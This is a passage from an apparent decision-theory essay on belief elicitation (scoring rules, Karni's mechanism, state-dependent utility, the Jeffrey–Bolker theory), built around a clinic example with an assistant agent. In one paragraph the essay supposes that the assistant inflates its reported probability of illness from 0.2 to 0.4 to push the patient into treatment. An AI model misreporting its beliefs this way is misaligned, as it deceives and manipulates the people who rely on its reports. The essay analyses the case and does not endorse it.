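A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected payment. Armantier and Treich (2010) describe in *Eliciting Beliefs* how to construct all such rules for a single event. Each rule comes from a strictly convex curve *g* over the numbers from 0 to 1. If the agent reports *q*, the payment is the height of the curve's tangent at *q*, measured at 1 if the event occurs and at 0 if it doesn't. The tangent is a straight line, so an agent with credence *p* expects a payment equal to the tangent's height at *p*. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the agent can't expect more than *g*(*p*), which is the expected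 payment from reporting *p*. The quadratic score uses the curve *g*(*q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*).

### Risk aversion

These arguments assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. If the assistant instead values a payment by its square root, it chooses *q* to maximise

$$0.2\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} + 0.8\sqrt{1-q^2}$$

and its best report is about 0.26. An honest report of 0.2 would pay 0.36 if the patient is ill and 0.96 if the patient is healthy. Reporting 0.26 narrows the gap to 0.45 and 0.93, which is worth a slightly lower expected payment to a risk-averse agent. Armantier and Treich prove that, under any proper rule that pays the same in both cases for a report of 1/2, risk aversion moves reports towards 1/2, and greater risk aversion moves them further.

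De Finetti's answer was to keep the payments small, since a smooth utility is almost linear over a small range. He called this assumption the "hypothesis of rigidity", and Kadane and Winkler (1987) discuss it in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*. The assumption is plausible if the agent thinks about its total wealth. An assistant that already owns ten times the largest payment, and whose utility is the square root of its wealth, would report about 0.204. But if it considers each payment in isolation, shrinking all the payments by the same factor doesn't change its report, because their square roots also shrink by a common factor. Armantier and Treich show that smaller payments can increase the bias for some utilities.

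Another remedy is to measure the bias and correct for it. The economist Theo Offerman and his coauthors do this with events of known probability (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson 2022, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*). If the assistant reports 0.26 for a known chance of 0.2, an interviewer can read its report of 0.26 for illness as a credence of 0.2.

### Paying in chances of a prize

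Paying the agent in chances of winning one fixed prize makes the correction unnecessary. The assistant now wins 8 dollars with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the patient is ill and 1 − *q*² if the patient is healthy. If winning has utility *v* and not winning has utility *w*, the expected utility of a report is

$$w + (v-w) \times (\text{overall chance of winning})$$

Only two amounts of money are possible, so the shape of the utility function between them doesn't matter. The agent should maximise its overall chance of winning, which has the same expression as the expected payment above, so honesty is again best. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, present this as a general principle for eliciting honest opinions when attitudes to risk are unknown. The quadratic version is the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui introduced in 2013.

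Edi Karni's mechanism, from 2009, uses a comparison instead of a scoring formula:

1. The assistant reports a number *q* as its credence in illness.
2. The interviewer draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If *r* is at most *q*, the assistant gets a bet that pays the prize if the patient is ill.
4. If *r* is greater than *q*, the assistant gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability *r*, whatever the patient's condition.

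With a credence of 0.2, the assistant considers the bet as good as a 20 percent chance of the prize. Reporting 0.3 matters only if *r* falls between 0.2 and 0.3, in which case the assistant gets the bet although the lottery offers a better chance. Reporting 0.1 matters only if *r* falls between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case it gets the lottery although the bet is better. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, because it is at least as good as any other report for every *r*.

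Averaging over all values of *r*, the chance of winning is

$$\int_0^q p\,dr + \int_q^1 r\,dr = \frac{1+p^2}{2} - \frac{(q-p)^2}{2}$$

so Karni's mechanism is also a quadratic score paid in chances, with half the penalty for an error.

Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, suggests describing such mechanisms as a list of choices. The assistant chooses between the bet and a lottery with a 1 percent chance of the prize, then between the bet and a lottery with a 2 percent chance, and so on. The interviewer carries out one of these choices at random. The assistant's credence is the chance at which it switches from the bet to the lottery, so it never has to state a number.

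### A stake in the event

All these methods assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event occurs. Take an agent with credence 0.3 in an event, to whom the prize is worth 2 if the event occurs and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent buys a ticket at a betting quotient *b*, it gains 1 − *b* if the event occurs and loses *b* otherwise. It breaks even when

$$0.3 \times 2 \times (1-b) = 0.7 \times 1 \times b, \qquad b = \frac{0.6}{1.3} \approx 0.46$$

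With a quadratic score in money, the agent maximises

$$0.6\,[1-(1-q)^2] + 0.7\,[1-q^2]$$

The derivative, 1.2(1 − *q*) − 1.4*q*, is zero at *q* = 0.6/1.3. When the payment is in chances instead of money, the brackets contain probabilities of winning, but the expression and the best report are the same.

In Karni's mechanism, the bet is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The lottery may pay out whether or not the event occurs, so it is worth *r*(0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.3*r*. The two are equally good when *r* = 0.6/1.3, so the agent again reports about 0.46.

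In general, if the prize is worth *k* times as much when the event occurs, the best report satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A report of 0.46 could come from a credence of 0.46 with *k* = 1, a credence of 0.30 with *k* = 2, or a credence of 0.63 with *k* = 1/2, and the interviewer can't tell which. This is the rescaling of probabilities and utilities from the previous section, applied to bets. Baccelli gives an extreme case, in which a local expert expects a candidate to win an election but would be so distressed by the result that no payoff would matter to them afterwards. In this case *k* is 0, so the expert's best report is 0 despite expecting the candidate to win.

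An agent can have a *k* other than 1 without any unusual attitude to money. For example, a farmer who values wealth by its square root will have 10,000 dollars if it rains and 2,500 if there is a drought. The square root rises twice as steeply at 2,500 as at 10,000, so a small prize is worth twice as much to the farmer in a drought. If the farmer's credence in a drought is 0.3, all the methods return about 0.46. Making the prize smaller doesn't correct this, because the ratio stays at 2.

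Kadane and Winkler analysed such cases in a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted. They considered lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which are tickets that pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. An expert has a stake in an event if their wealth depends on it apart from the payments for the report. The table shows when the reported number equals the expert's credence:

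| Method | Utility linear in money | Nonlinear utility, no stake | Nonlinear utility and a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | equal | equal | may differ |
| Scoring rules and promissory notes | equal | may differ, but equal in the limit as payments approach 0 | may differ |

The farmer belongs in the last column. When payments are small, utility is almost linear within each state, but its slope can still differ between the two. Kadane and Winkler therefore proposed in 1987 to extend de Finetti's hypothesis by requiring that the expert's wealth, apart from the payments, be independent of the event. This requirement isn't enough if an agent's utility depends directly on the event, as the distressed expert's does. The first column also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same in every state.

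Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme distortions in a market at equilibrium. Suppose anyone can buy or sell tickets on an event at 0.40 per dollar of prize. An agent with credence 0.3, 100 dollars and logarithmic utility will sell tickets until it has 75 dollars if the event occurs and about 117 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth about 1.56 times as much to the agent if the event occurs, so its best report for a small payment is 0.40, the market price. Another agent with credence 0.5 would buy tickets until its best report was also 0.40, so the reports would give no information about either agent's credence.

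Armantier and Treich tested the effect of stakes by having people report the probabilities of outcomes of two ten-sided dice under a quadratic scoring rule. Subjects reported significantly lower probabilities when they would also receive a bonus if the event occurred, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people who would be richer if it did. When subjects could also bet on the event, those who bet more gave more biased reports.

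### How people respond to the incentives

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized scoring rule with about 60 students in each version of their experiment. They told the students the probability that a red urn, rather than a blue one, had been selected, and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. They told every student that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the chances of winning for each possible report.

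| | Students who saw the chances | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All incorrect reports | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| Incorrect reports when the true chance was not 0.5 | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Reports that moved towards 0.5 when the true chance was not 0.5 | 28.3% | 5.8% |

Showing students the incentives roughly doubled the rate of incorrect reports. Risk aversion can't explain this under expected utility, and the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. A better explanation is that a small error barely lowers the overall chance of winning, while its effect on the chance of winning with each urn is easy to see. If the chance that the urn is red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead lowers the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36 to 51 percent. A report of 0.5 gives a 75 percent chance with either urn, and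 several students wrote that they chose it for this reason.

A calculator that combined the two chances into one reduced incorrect reports to 32.5 percent and removed the pull towards 0.5, although the overall reduction was not statistically significant. In another version, where students learned about the incentives only from feedback after each round, the rate of incorrect reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Danz and colleagues also asked people to choose among the pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs, and most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

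These distortions can change the conclusions of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the numerical incentives, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why men competed more often. When participants saw the incentives, the reported gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

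Errors are easy to detect when the probability is known, but someone reporting a credence that a patient is ill has no given number to repeat. The students also did a task closer to that case, updating their reports after seeing balls from the selected urn. Among those who saw the incentives, 33 percent of the updated reports were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most other versions. This effect is in the same direction as the one for known probabilities, but smaller.

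Karni's mechanism seems to have a similar problem. It is a form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which a random number determines what the agent receives. In the conference presentation *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports that revealing this method's incentives to subjects also increased false reports, because subjects misunderstood the incentives. In a wider review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

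The way the mechanism is presented can affect how accurately it elicits beliefs. Hao and Houser (2011), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two versions that Karni had proposed. In one, the subject declares a number. In the other, a clock raises the chance offered by the lottery until the subject stops it or it reaches the random number. The clock version elicited beliefs more accurately when enough of the subjects were naive, partly because they were more likely to use the dominant strategy.

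Tsakas (2019), in *Obvious belief elicitation*, proves that honesty is obviously dominant when the clock falls, which it isn't when the clock rises. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the point where the agent could first depart from it, its worst result is at least as good as the best result of departing. Honesty fails this test on a rising clock because an agent who stops too early might still get a lottery that is certain to pay. On a falling clock, an agent who stops too early gets the bet, while one who continues until the clock reaches its credence gets either the same bet or a lottery that is better than the bet. If the agent lets the clock fall past its credence, it can get only a lottery that is worse than the bet or the bet it could already have had.

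### Asking without a reward

In the binarized scoring experiment, the students who reported most accurately did not know exactly how their reports affected their pay, and only one of the 60 asked for the details. They may have trusted the experimenters' statement that accurate reporting was best. An interviewer might therefore ask for a credence and offer no reward. Armantier and Treich found that reports without real payments were less biased but noisier. Danz and colleagues cite other studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to pay.

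If an agent is asked for his credence directly, without a prize, neither risk aversion nor the prize's dependence on the event can distort his report. The question also gives him no new reason to influence the event. Baccelli imagines an archer who can win 100 dollars by missing a target and so may miss it on purpose. His bets are then a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. Asking him avoids this problem, but the interviewer must assume that he answers sincerely and knows his own credence.

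An agent's report may be insincere when the agent cares what the interviewer will do with it. The patient who assigns a loss of 5 to needless treatment and 8 to a missed illness should accept treatment only if the probability of illness is above 5/13 (about 0.385). If the assistant honestly reports 0.2, the patient will wait. But treating is better by 0.8 according to the assistant's own losses, so the assistant would do better to report 0.4, which would lead the patient to accept treatment. The assistant's values would then affect its report even though nobody had offered it a prize.

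A large enough prize could make the assistant report honestly again. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.385 instead of 0.2 lowers the assistant's chance of winning by about 3.4 percentage points. To outweigh the 0.8 the assistant gains by exaggerating, the prize would have to be worth more than 23 times as much as avoiding a needless treatment.

A sincere agent can still be wrong about its own credences. An assistant that has never thought about the probability of illness may give a round number, or say 50 percent to mean that it has no idea. The interviewer can make the task easier by asking it to compare the probability of illness with the probability that a wheel with ten equal sectors lands on certain sectors, with no prize on either event. But the assistant may sincerely judge illness to be as probable as landing on two of the ten sectors and still make choices as if its credence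 were 0.1.

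## What makes a separately elicited credence and utility a single representation?

Suppose an interviewer has avoided these distortions and found that the assistant has a credence of 0.2 in illness, with losses of 8 for a missed illness and 1 for a needless treatment. The assistant may still wait, even though treating has the lower expected loss, because it acts as if the most probable state were certain when nobody states the chances. This breaks none of the axioms behind the two measurements, because they cover only comparisons between events and comparisons between lotteries with stated chances, not acts whose outcomes depend on whether the patient is ill.

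The simplest condition linking the credence to the utility is that the agent treats a credence like a stated chance of the same size. Waiting must then be as good as a lottery with a 0.2 chance of a missed illness and a 0.8 chance of correct care, and treating must be as good as one with a 0.8 chance of a needless treatment and a 0.2 chance of correct care. The first lottery has an expected loss of 1.6 and the second 0.8, so the assistant prefers the second and must also prefer to treat. If the condition holds for every act, the credence and the utility together represent the agent's preferences, because the utility already ranks the lotteries.

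This version assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, the lottery has to specify the state as well as the outcome, for example "a missed illness in an ill patient".

### Two rankings that agree within each state

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, prove a theorem about lotteries of this kind for an agent with two preference rankings. One ranks acts, which assign each state a lottery over the prizes available in that state. The other ranks state–prize lotteries, which give a stated chance to each pair of a state and a prize. The clinic has four such pairs: correct care of an ill patient, a missed illness in an ill patient, correct care of a healthy patient and needless treatment of a healthy patient. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one doesn't require the assistant to imagine a missed illness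 in a healthy patient.

A state–prize lottery specifies the chance of illness, so the agent evaluates it without using their own credence. If the agent's ranking of these lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it yields a utility *u*(*x*, *s*) for each prize *x* in each state *s*. If the agent's ranking of acts satisfies the same axioms, it yields numbers *w*(*x*, *s*) that combine credence and utility.

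The linking condition is that the two rankings agree within each state. Suppose two acts differ only in what they yield if the patient is ill. The agent must then rank them in the same order as two state–prize lotteries that differ in the same way. Within a single state, *w* and *u* therefore represent the same preferences among lotteries, so one is a positive affine transformation of the other:

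$$w(x,s) = c(s)\,u(x,s) + d(s), \qquad P(s) = \frac{c(s)}{\sum_t c(t)}$$

The constant *d*(*s*) can't affect a choice, as in Anscombe and Aumann's proof. But Anscombe and Aumann compare every state with one utility that they assume all states share, while Karni and Schmeidler compare each state with a utility measured for that state.

In the clinic example, suppose the assistant is indifferent between treating and waiting with a backup test that catches half of all illnesses. The assistant then gives a missed illness twice the weight of a needless treatment, where weight is credence times loss. An assistant with a credence of 0.2 in illness and losses of 8 for a missed illness and 1 for a needless treatment would be indifferent, since 0.2 × 8 is twice 0.8 × 1. So would the assistant that has a credence of 0.5 and values outcomes differently when the patient is healthy, since its losses are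 3.2 and 1.6. The interviewer can distinguish the two assistants by asking each at what stated chance of illness it would be indifferent between treating and waiting.

| Assistant | Weight ratio shown by its acts | Stated chance at which it is indifferent | Ratio of losses | Recovered credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credence 0.2 | 2 to 1 | 1/9 | 8 to 1 | 0.2 |
| credence 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 1/3 | 2 to 1 | 0.5 |

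Dividing the weight ratio by the loss ratio gives the odds of illness, which are 1 to 4 for one assistant and 1 to 1 for the other.

The theorem doesn't determine a probability for every state. Karni and Schmeidler distinguish these cases:

| | Prizes differ in value in this state | All prizes in this state are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's ranking of acts depends on the prize here | positive probability | the axioms exclude this |
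| The agent's ranking of acts does not depend on the prize here | probability 0 | undetermined |

Unlike Savage's theorem, this one distinguishes a death that the agent considers impossible from one after which nothing would matter to the agent, but it can't determine the probability of the second. A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), states that the probability is unique once we condition on the states in which the agent prefers some prizes to others.

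Baccelli illustrates what the theorem adds with a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will cure her or kill her. If she lives, he values money in proportion to its amount. His bets are supposed to reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive. The table gives four ways he might value *x* dollars if she dies.

| Value of *x* dollars if she dies | His credence in her death | What Savage's method finds | Karni and Schmeidler's method |
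|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (he becomes cautious) | 1/2 | the more probable event depends on the prize | recovers 1/2 |
| −*x* (he becomes an ascetic) | 1/3 | her death ranks below an impossible event | recovers 1/3 |
| constant (nothing matters to him) | 1/2 | her death has probability 0 | undetermined |
| *x*/2 (he enjoys everything less) | 1/2 | her death has probability 1/3 | recovers 1/2 |

### One hypothetical probability is not enough

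*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires the agent to report only how it would rank acts if it held one particular hypothetical probability. This ranking must be consistent with the agent's actual preferences. According to the restatement of the result in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987), the hypothetical and actual rankings together determine the ratio of the probabilities of any two states in which the prize affects the agent's actual preferences.

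Let *a*(*s*) be the weight that the agent's actual preferences give to some improvement in state *s*, and let *â*(*s*) be the weight that it has under the hypothetical probability *P̂*. The probability then satisfies

$$P(s) \propto \hat P(s)\,\frac{a(s)}{\hat a(s)}$$

The assistant's actual weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Suppose that when it imagines a 1/2 chance of illness, the ratio is 8 to 1. The formula gives odds of 2/8, so the assistant's credence is 0.2.

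In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin point out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique result. For example, suppose the assistant regards a missed illness as less serious when it imagines the illness is rarer. At a hypothetical chance of 1/3, it assigns losses of 4 and 1, and its weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The formula now gives odds of 1 to 2, so its credence would be 1/3. Each hypothetical ranking agrees with the actual one within each state, so either passes the consistency test on its own.

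Karni and Schmeidler's theorem excludes this assistant because a single ranking has to cover state–prize lotteries with every chance of illness, and the independence axiom then requires one utility function for all of them. Karni and Mongin conclude that this system gives a unique probability. They add that this probability may differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when the agent's preferences look state-independent, and that it then represents the agent's beliefs better. The assistant with a credence of 0.5 is an example, because Anscombe and Aumann's method would assign it a credence of 0.2.

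When the prizes are amounts of money rather than lotteries, agreement within states must also take a stronger form. Two rankings can both place more money above less in every state and still differ on how much each extra dollar matters. Wakker therefore requires them to agree on which improvements are larger. If the hypothetical ranking treats a rise from 0 to 10 dollars in some state as at least as great an improvement as a rise from 20 to 30, the actual ranking can't treat it as a smaller one. With at least three states in which the prize matters, this requirement is enough to separate probability from utility.

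### Any two constrain the third

These theorems suggest a working rule for separate elicitation. Choose an improvement in each state, such as correct care instead of a missed illness, and let *g*(*s*) be the gain in utility from it. If the agent maximises expected utility, the weight of the improvement in its choices satisfies

$$a(s) \propto P(s)\,g(s)$$

Measuring any two of these three quantities therefore constrains the third. Here is what remains free in each case, provided that the agent's preferences cover enough acts to determine the weights:

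| Elicited | What they determine | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| choices and utilities | the relative credences of states where outcomes differ in value | credences in states where all outcomes are equally good |
| choices and credences | utility differences, on one scale for all states with positive credence | the unit, a separate constant for each state, and utilities in states with credence 0 |
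| credences and utilities | the ranking of acts that expected utility requires | whether the agent actually has that ranking |

To recover credences from choices and utilities, the interviewer must measure utilities on a common scale across states. Separate standard gambles for ill and healthy patients would give two scales with unrelated units, and rescaling one of them could again make any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fit the choices.

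The separate constants in the second row limit which outcomes we can compare. If we know the assistant's credences and choices, we can work out how much worse a missed illness is than correct care of an ill patient, but not whether the assistant would rather have an ill patient who gets correct care or a healthy patient who does, because no act it can choose changes the patient's condition.

If we measure credences, utilities and preferences separately, we can use the uniqueness result to test whether they agree. With a credence of 0.2 and losses of 8 for a missed illness and 1 for unnecessary treatment, the assistant should be indifferent between treating and waiting with a backup test that catches half of all illnesses. If it is instead indifferent when the backup test catches three quarters, the weight ratio is 4 to 1, twice the ratio implied by the elicited numbers. Either a credence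 of 1/3 or a loss of 16 for a missed illness would explain this, with the other elicited numbers unchanged. The mismatch alone doesn't show which number to correct, or whether the assistant maximises expected utility at all.

Passing the test shows that the credence and the utility jointly represent the agent's choices. It doesn't quite show that each is accurate, because two errors can cancel. If the assistant's true credence is 0.2 and its true losses are 8 and 1, but it reports a credence of 0.5 and losses of 3.2 and 1.6, its reports still predict every choice. Errors are less likely to cancel this way if the two procedures don't share a source of error.

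### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that dispenses with both impossible acts and lotteries with stated chances. The agent ranks propositions, such as "the patient has flu", by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For propositions *A* and *B* that can't both be true,

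$$D(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

The ranking usually fits many pairs of probability and desirability functions. Bolker's theorem assumes that propositions are finely divisible, and it implies that all the alternatives have the form

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[cD(A)+d], \qquad D'(A) = \frac{aD(A)+b}{cD(A)+d}$$

*ad* − *bc* must be positive, and *cD*(*A*) + *d* must be positive for every proposition *A* with positive probability and equal 1 for the certain proposition. If *c* is 0, the probability stays the same and the desirabilities change only in unit and zero point. If *c* isn't 0, both the probability and desirability functions change.

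For example, suppose the assistant knows that the patient has a cold, flu or pneumonia. The alternative pair in this table uses *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1/4 and *d* = 1:

| Proposition | Credence | Desirability | Alternative credence | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| cold or flu | 3/4 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| flu | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| cold or pneumonia | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
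| any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| flu or pneumonia | 1/2 | −2 | 3/4 | −4/3 |
| pneumonia | 1/4 | −4 | 1/2 | −2 |

Both pairs rank the propositions in the same order, with the same ties. But a cold is twice as probable as pneumonia in the original pair and half as probable in the alternative. So the assistant's preferences don't even determine which illness it considers more likely.

This freedom is narrower than the rescaling of probabilities and utilities in Savage's theory, which can multiply each state's probability by its own factor. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory the factor depends only on desirability, so equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probabilities. If the certain proposition has desirability 0, *d* must be 1, and the possible credences in a cold, flu and pneumonia are 1/2 + *c*, 1/4 and 1/4 − *c*. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit,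 *c* must be 0, and the probability is unique.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by confidence and requires a single probability to fit both rankings. If the assistant is more confident in a cold than in pneumonia, *c* must be above −1/8. This rules out the alternative in the table but still allows any credence in pneumonia below 3/8. But if the assistant considers flu and pneumonia equally probable, 1/4 must equal 1/4 − *c*, so *c* is 0 and no alternative remains. In general, one tie between propositions that have positive probability but different desirabilities fixes the probability, because any nonzero *c* would multiply their probabilities by different factors.

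The two rankings can also conflict. An assistant that is more confident in flu than in either of the other causes can't have these preferences. Flu has a probability of only 1/4, while a cold and pneumonia together have a probability of 3/4, so at least one of them has a probability of 3/8 or more. Adding a confidence ranking therefore makes the representation unique only when the agent's beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other.

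### Are hypothetical preferences acceptable evidence?

Many economists accept only evidence from choices that an agent could actually make. Preferences between Karni and Schmeidler's state–prize lotteries can go beyond such choices, and Baccelli explains how this depends on the chances the lotteries assign. If two lotteries both give illness a chance equal to the assistant's credence in it, preferring one amounts to an ordinary choice between acts. If both give illness the same chance but the assistant's credence differs from it, the preference is counterfactual because it concerns what the assistant would choose if its credence equalled that chance. If one lottery makes illness certain and the other makes health certain, nobody could choose between them while holding a single credence in illness.

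Karni and Schmeidler defend these comparisons with the example of a football fan who can go to the stadium or watch at home. The fan can easily plan to stay at home unless the forecast chance of rain is below 10 percent. It is harder to say what choice would reveal whether the fan prefers being at the stadium in the rain to being at home in the sunshine, but the comparison makes sense. Baccelli adds that Savage's impossible acts create a similar difficulty.

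One reply to the objection is to accept the agent's testimony. Nau, quoted by Baccelli, held that true probabilities have to be taken as basic and that only "unsubstantiated verbal reports" can reveal them. Separate elicitation already relies on testimony for credences, so hypothetical questions about values add no new kind of evidence. They may be harder to answer, though, since the assistant may never have considered how it would act if half its patients were ill. The interviewer can partly check the testimony by comparing the assistant's answers within each state with its real choices.

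Another reply is to look for choices that change the probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land instead. The switch changes the traveller's chances of surviving and so reveals a preference between lotteries with different chances of the same states. The economist Jacques Drèze began to develop this approach in 1958.

For example, suppose the assistant could have vaccinated the patient and thinks this would have lowered the chance of illness from 0.2 to 0.1. An observer tries to replace the credence of 0.2 with 0.5 by multiplying the probability of illness by 2.5 and that of health by 0.625. With vaccination, the same factors give 0.25 and 0.5625, which sum to 0.8125 instead of 1. The observer could fix this only by letting the value of an outcome depend on whether the assistant had vaccinated the patient. If the value doesn't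 depend on that, the assistant's preferences about vaccination rule out the credence of 0.5.

With more states, the agent needs more ways of influencing them. The observer's factors must produce probabilities that sum to 1 for every action, so each action supplies an equation. If there are as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as states, the only solution is for every factor to be 1. Baccelli gives an example where three actions aren't enough. Their probabilities are (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4), but the middle set is the average of the other two, so it adds no independent equation. Factors of 2, 1 and 2/3 give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which fit the same choices.

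When the agent cannot affect an event, such as whether a newly arrived patient is already ill, new information may help where influence can't. The rescaled pairs in the clinic lead to the same acts after any test result, but they imply different chances of that result. If a test is positive for 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, a credence of 0.2 implies a 26 percent chance of a positive result, and a credence of 0.5 implies a 50 percent chance. If the assistant accepts clinic records that put the chance at 26 percent, only the credence of 0.2 fits.

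Drèze combines both kinds of evidence in the example of a sailor planning to cross the Atlantic. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that causes minor damage or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a crew changes the chance of losing the mast in a storm, but not the chance of a storm. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast gives him information about the storm. Neither option alone is enough to separate the sailor's probabilities from his utilities, but the two together are. Drèze concedes that his conditions will often fail, and his method assumes that the sailor's actions don't change how much he values the outcomes.

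Jay Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) considers an observer who sees how often an agent makes each choice, but not the information behind it. Lu shows that choices under two information conditions, one more informative than the other, can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. The method works because an agent's average credence after receiving information should equal its credence beforehand. Suppose the observer infers from the assistant's choices that 26 percent of test results are positive. For the assistant with a credence of 0.2, the credences after positive and negative results, weighted by how often each result occurs, average 0.2. For the one with a credence of 0.5, they would be 0.9 and 0.1, and their weighted average would be about 0.31 rather than 0.5. The observer can therefore reject the credence of 0.5, provided that the assistant's expectations about the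 test match its actual results.

### Incomplete judgements

If an agent cannot compare some acts, its preferences may fit a set of probability-utility pairs instead of a single pair. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that removing completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms weakens the separation of belief and value, because their state-independence axiom then guarantees only that at least one pair in the set has a state-independent utility.

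Averaging the expected utilities from two probability and utility pairs can make a prize's utility depend on the state. Nau discusses an example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with two states and three prizes, where the best and worst prizes have utilities 1 and 0. In one pair, the first state has a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize has a utility of 0.1. In the other, these values are 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose an agent prefers one act to another only when it has higher expected utility under both pairs. The average of the two expected utilities then also ranks the preferred act higher. But this average gives the middle prize a utility of about 0.33 in the first state and 0.23 in the second, although each original pair gives it the same utility in both states.

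One further judgement can reduce this set to a single pair. If the agent also judges that the middle prize has a utility of at least 0.11, state-independence requires the same minimum within each state. That excludes some of the averages, and those that remain imply a minimum of about 0.135. Repeating the argument raises the minimum to 0.202, 0.299 and eventually 0.4, which leaves only the pair with a probability of 0.3. In other examples, Anscombe and Aumann's axiom can't eliminate state-dependent functions in this way, so Nau adds a stronger axiom. With it, a set of pairs with state-independent utilities, together with their averages, always represents the preferences.

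An interviewer who measures credences and utilities separately may end up with a range for each and no record of which values belong together. Suppose two pairs are possible for the assistant: a credence of 0.1 in illness with a loss of 12 for missing it, or a credence of 0.3 with a loss of 4. A needless treatment has a loss of 1 in both. Waiting has an expected loss of 1.2 under either pair, while treating has an expected loss of 0.9 under the first and 0.7 under the second, so the assistant should treat. But an interviewer who records only that the credence is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss between 4 and 12 must also consider a credence of 0.1 with a loss of 4. Under that pair, waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 and treating 0.9, so the ranges alone don't settle whether to treat.

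### A doctor's probabilities and a patient's values

A credence and a utility can come from two different people. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.1 in illness and assigns a loss of 12 to missing it, while the patient has a credence of 0.3 and assigns a loss of 4. Each would choose treatment using their own numbers. But if we combine the doctor's credence with the patient's loss, waiting has the lower expected loss, at 0.4 compared with 0.9 for treating.

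This recommendation can still be right. If the doctor knows more about the illness and the patient has to live with the outcome, the patient has good reason to adopt the doctor's credence and keep their own values. The combined pair then represents the preferences the patient would have after accepting the doctor's opinion. It doesn't represent the doctor's preferences or the patient's current ones, so we can't test it against the choices either of them makes now. The linking condition here is a claim about whose judgement the patient should trust, and the doctor's expertise is the reason to accept it.

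Keeping the doctor's values out of the reported credence is especially important when there are no choices to check the credence and utility against. Suppose Mrs Smith wants her husband's opinion as a surgeon, and would have the operation only if her chance of surviving it were above 0.6. He thinks the chance is 1/2, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. An interviewer who infers his credence from his bets, and assumes that money has a constant value for him, would tell her that the chance is 2/3. She would then have the operation, although his actual credence is below the 0.6 that her own values require.

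## What does a learned reward function say once it is paired with reported credences?

Developers of artificial agents often get credences and utilities from different sources. They can ask an agent how probable an event is, but they usually describe its values with a reward function, which is fitted to data and assigns numerical scores to states and actions. If the data are the agent's choices, the fitted reward depends on what the agent believed when it chose. The agent's reported credences may differ from those beliefs, so a developer may be pairing the reward with the wrong credences.

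### What choices show about rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields.

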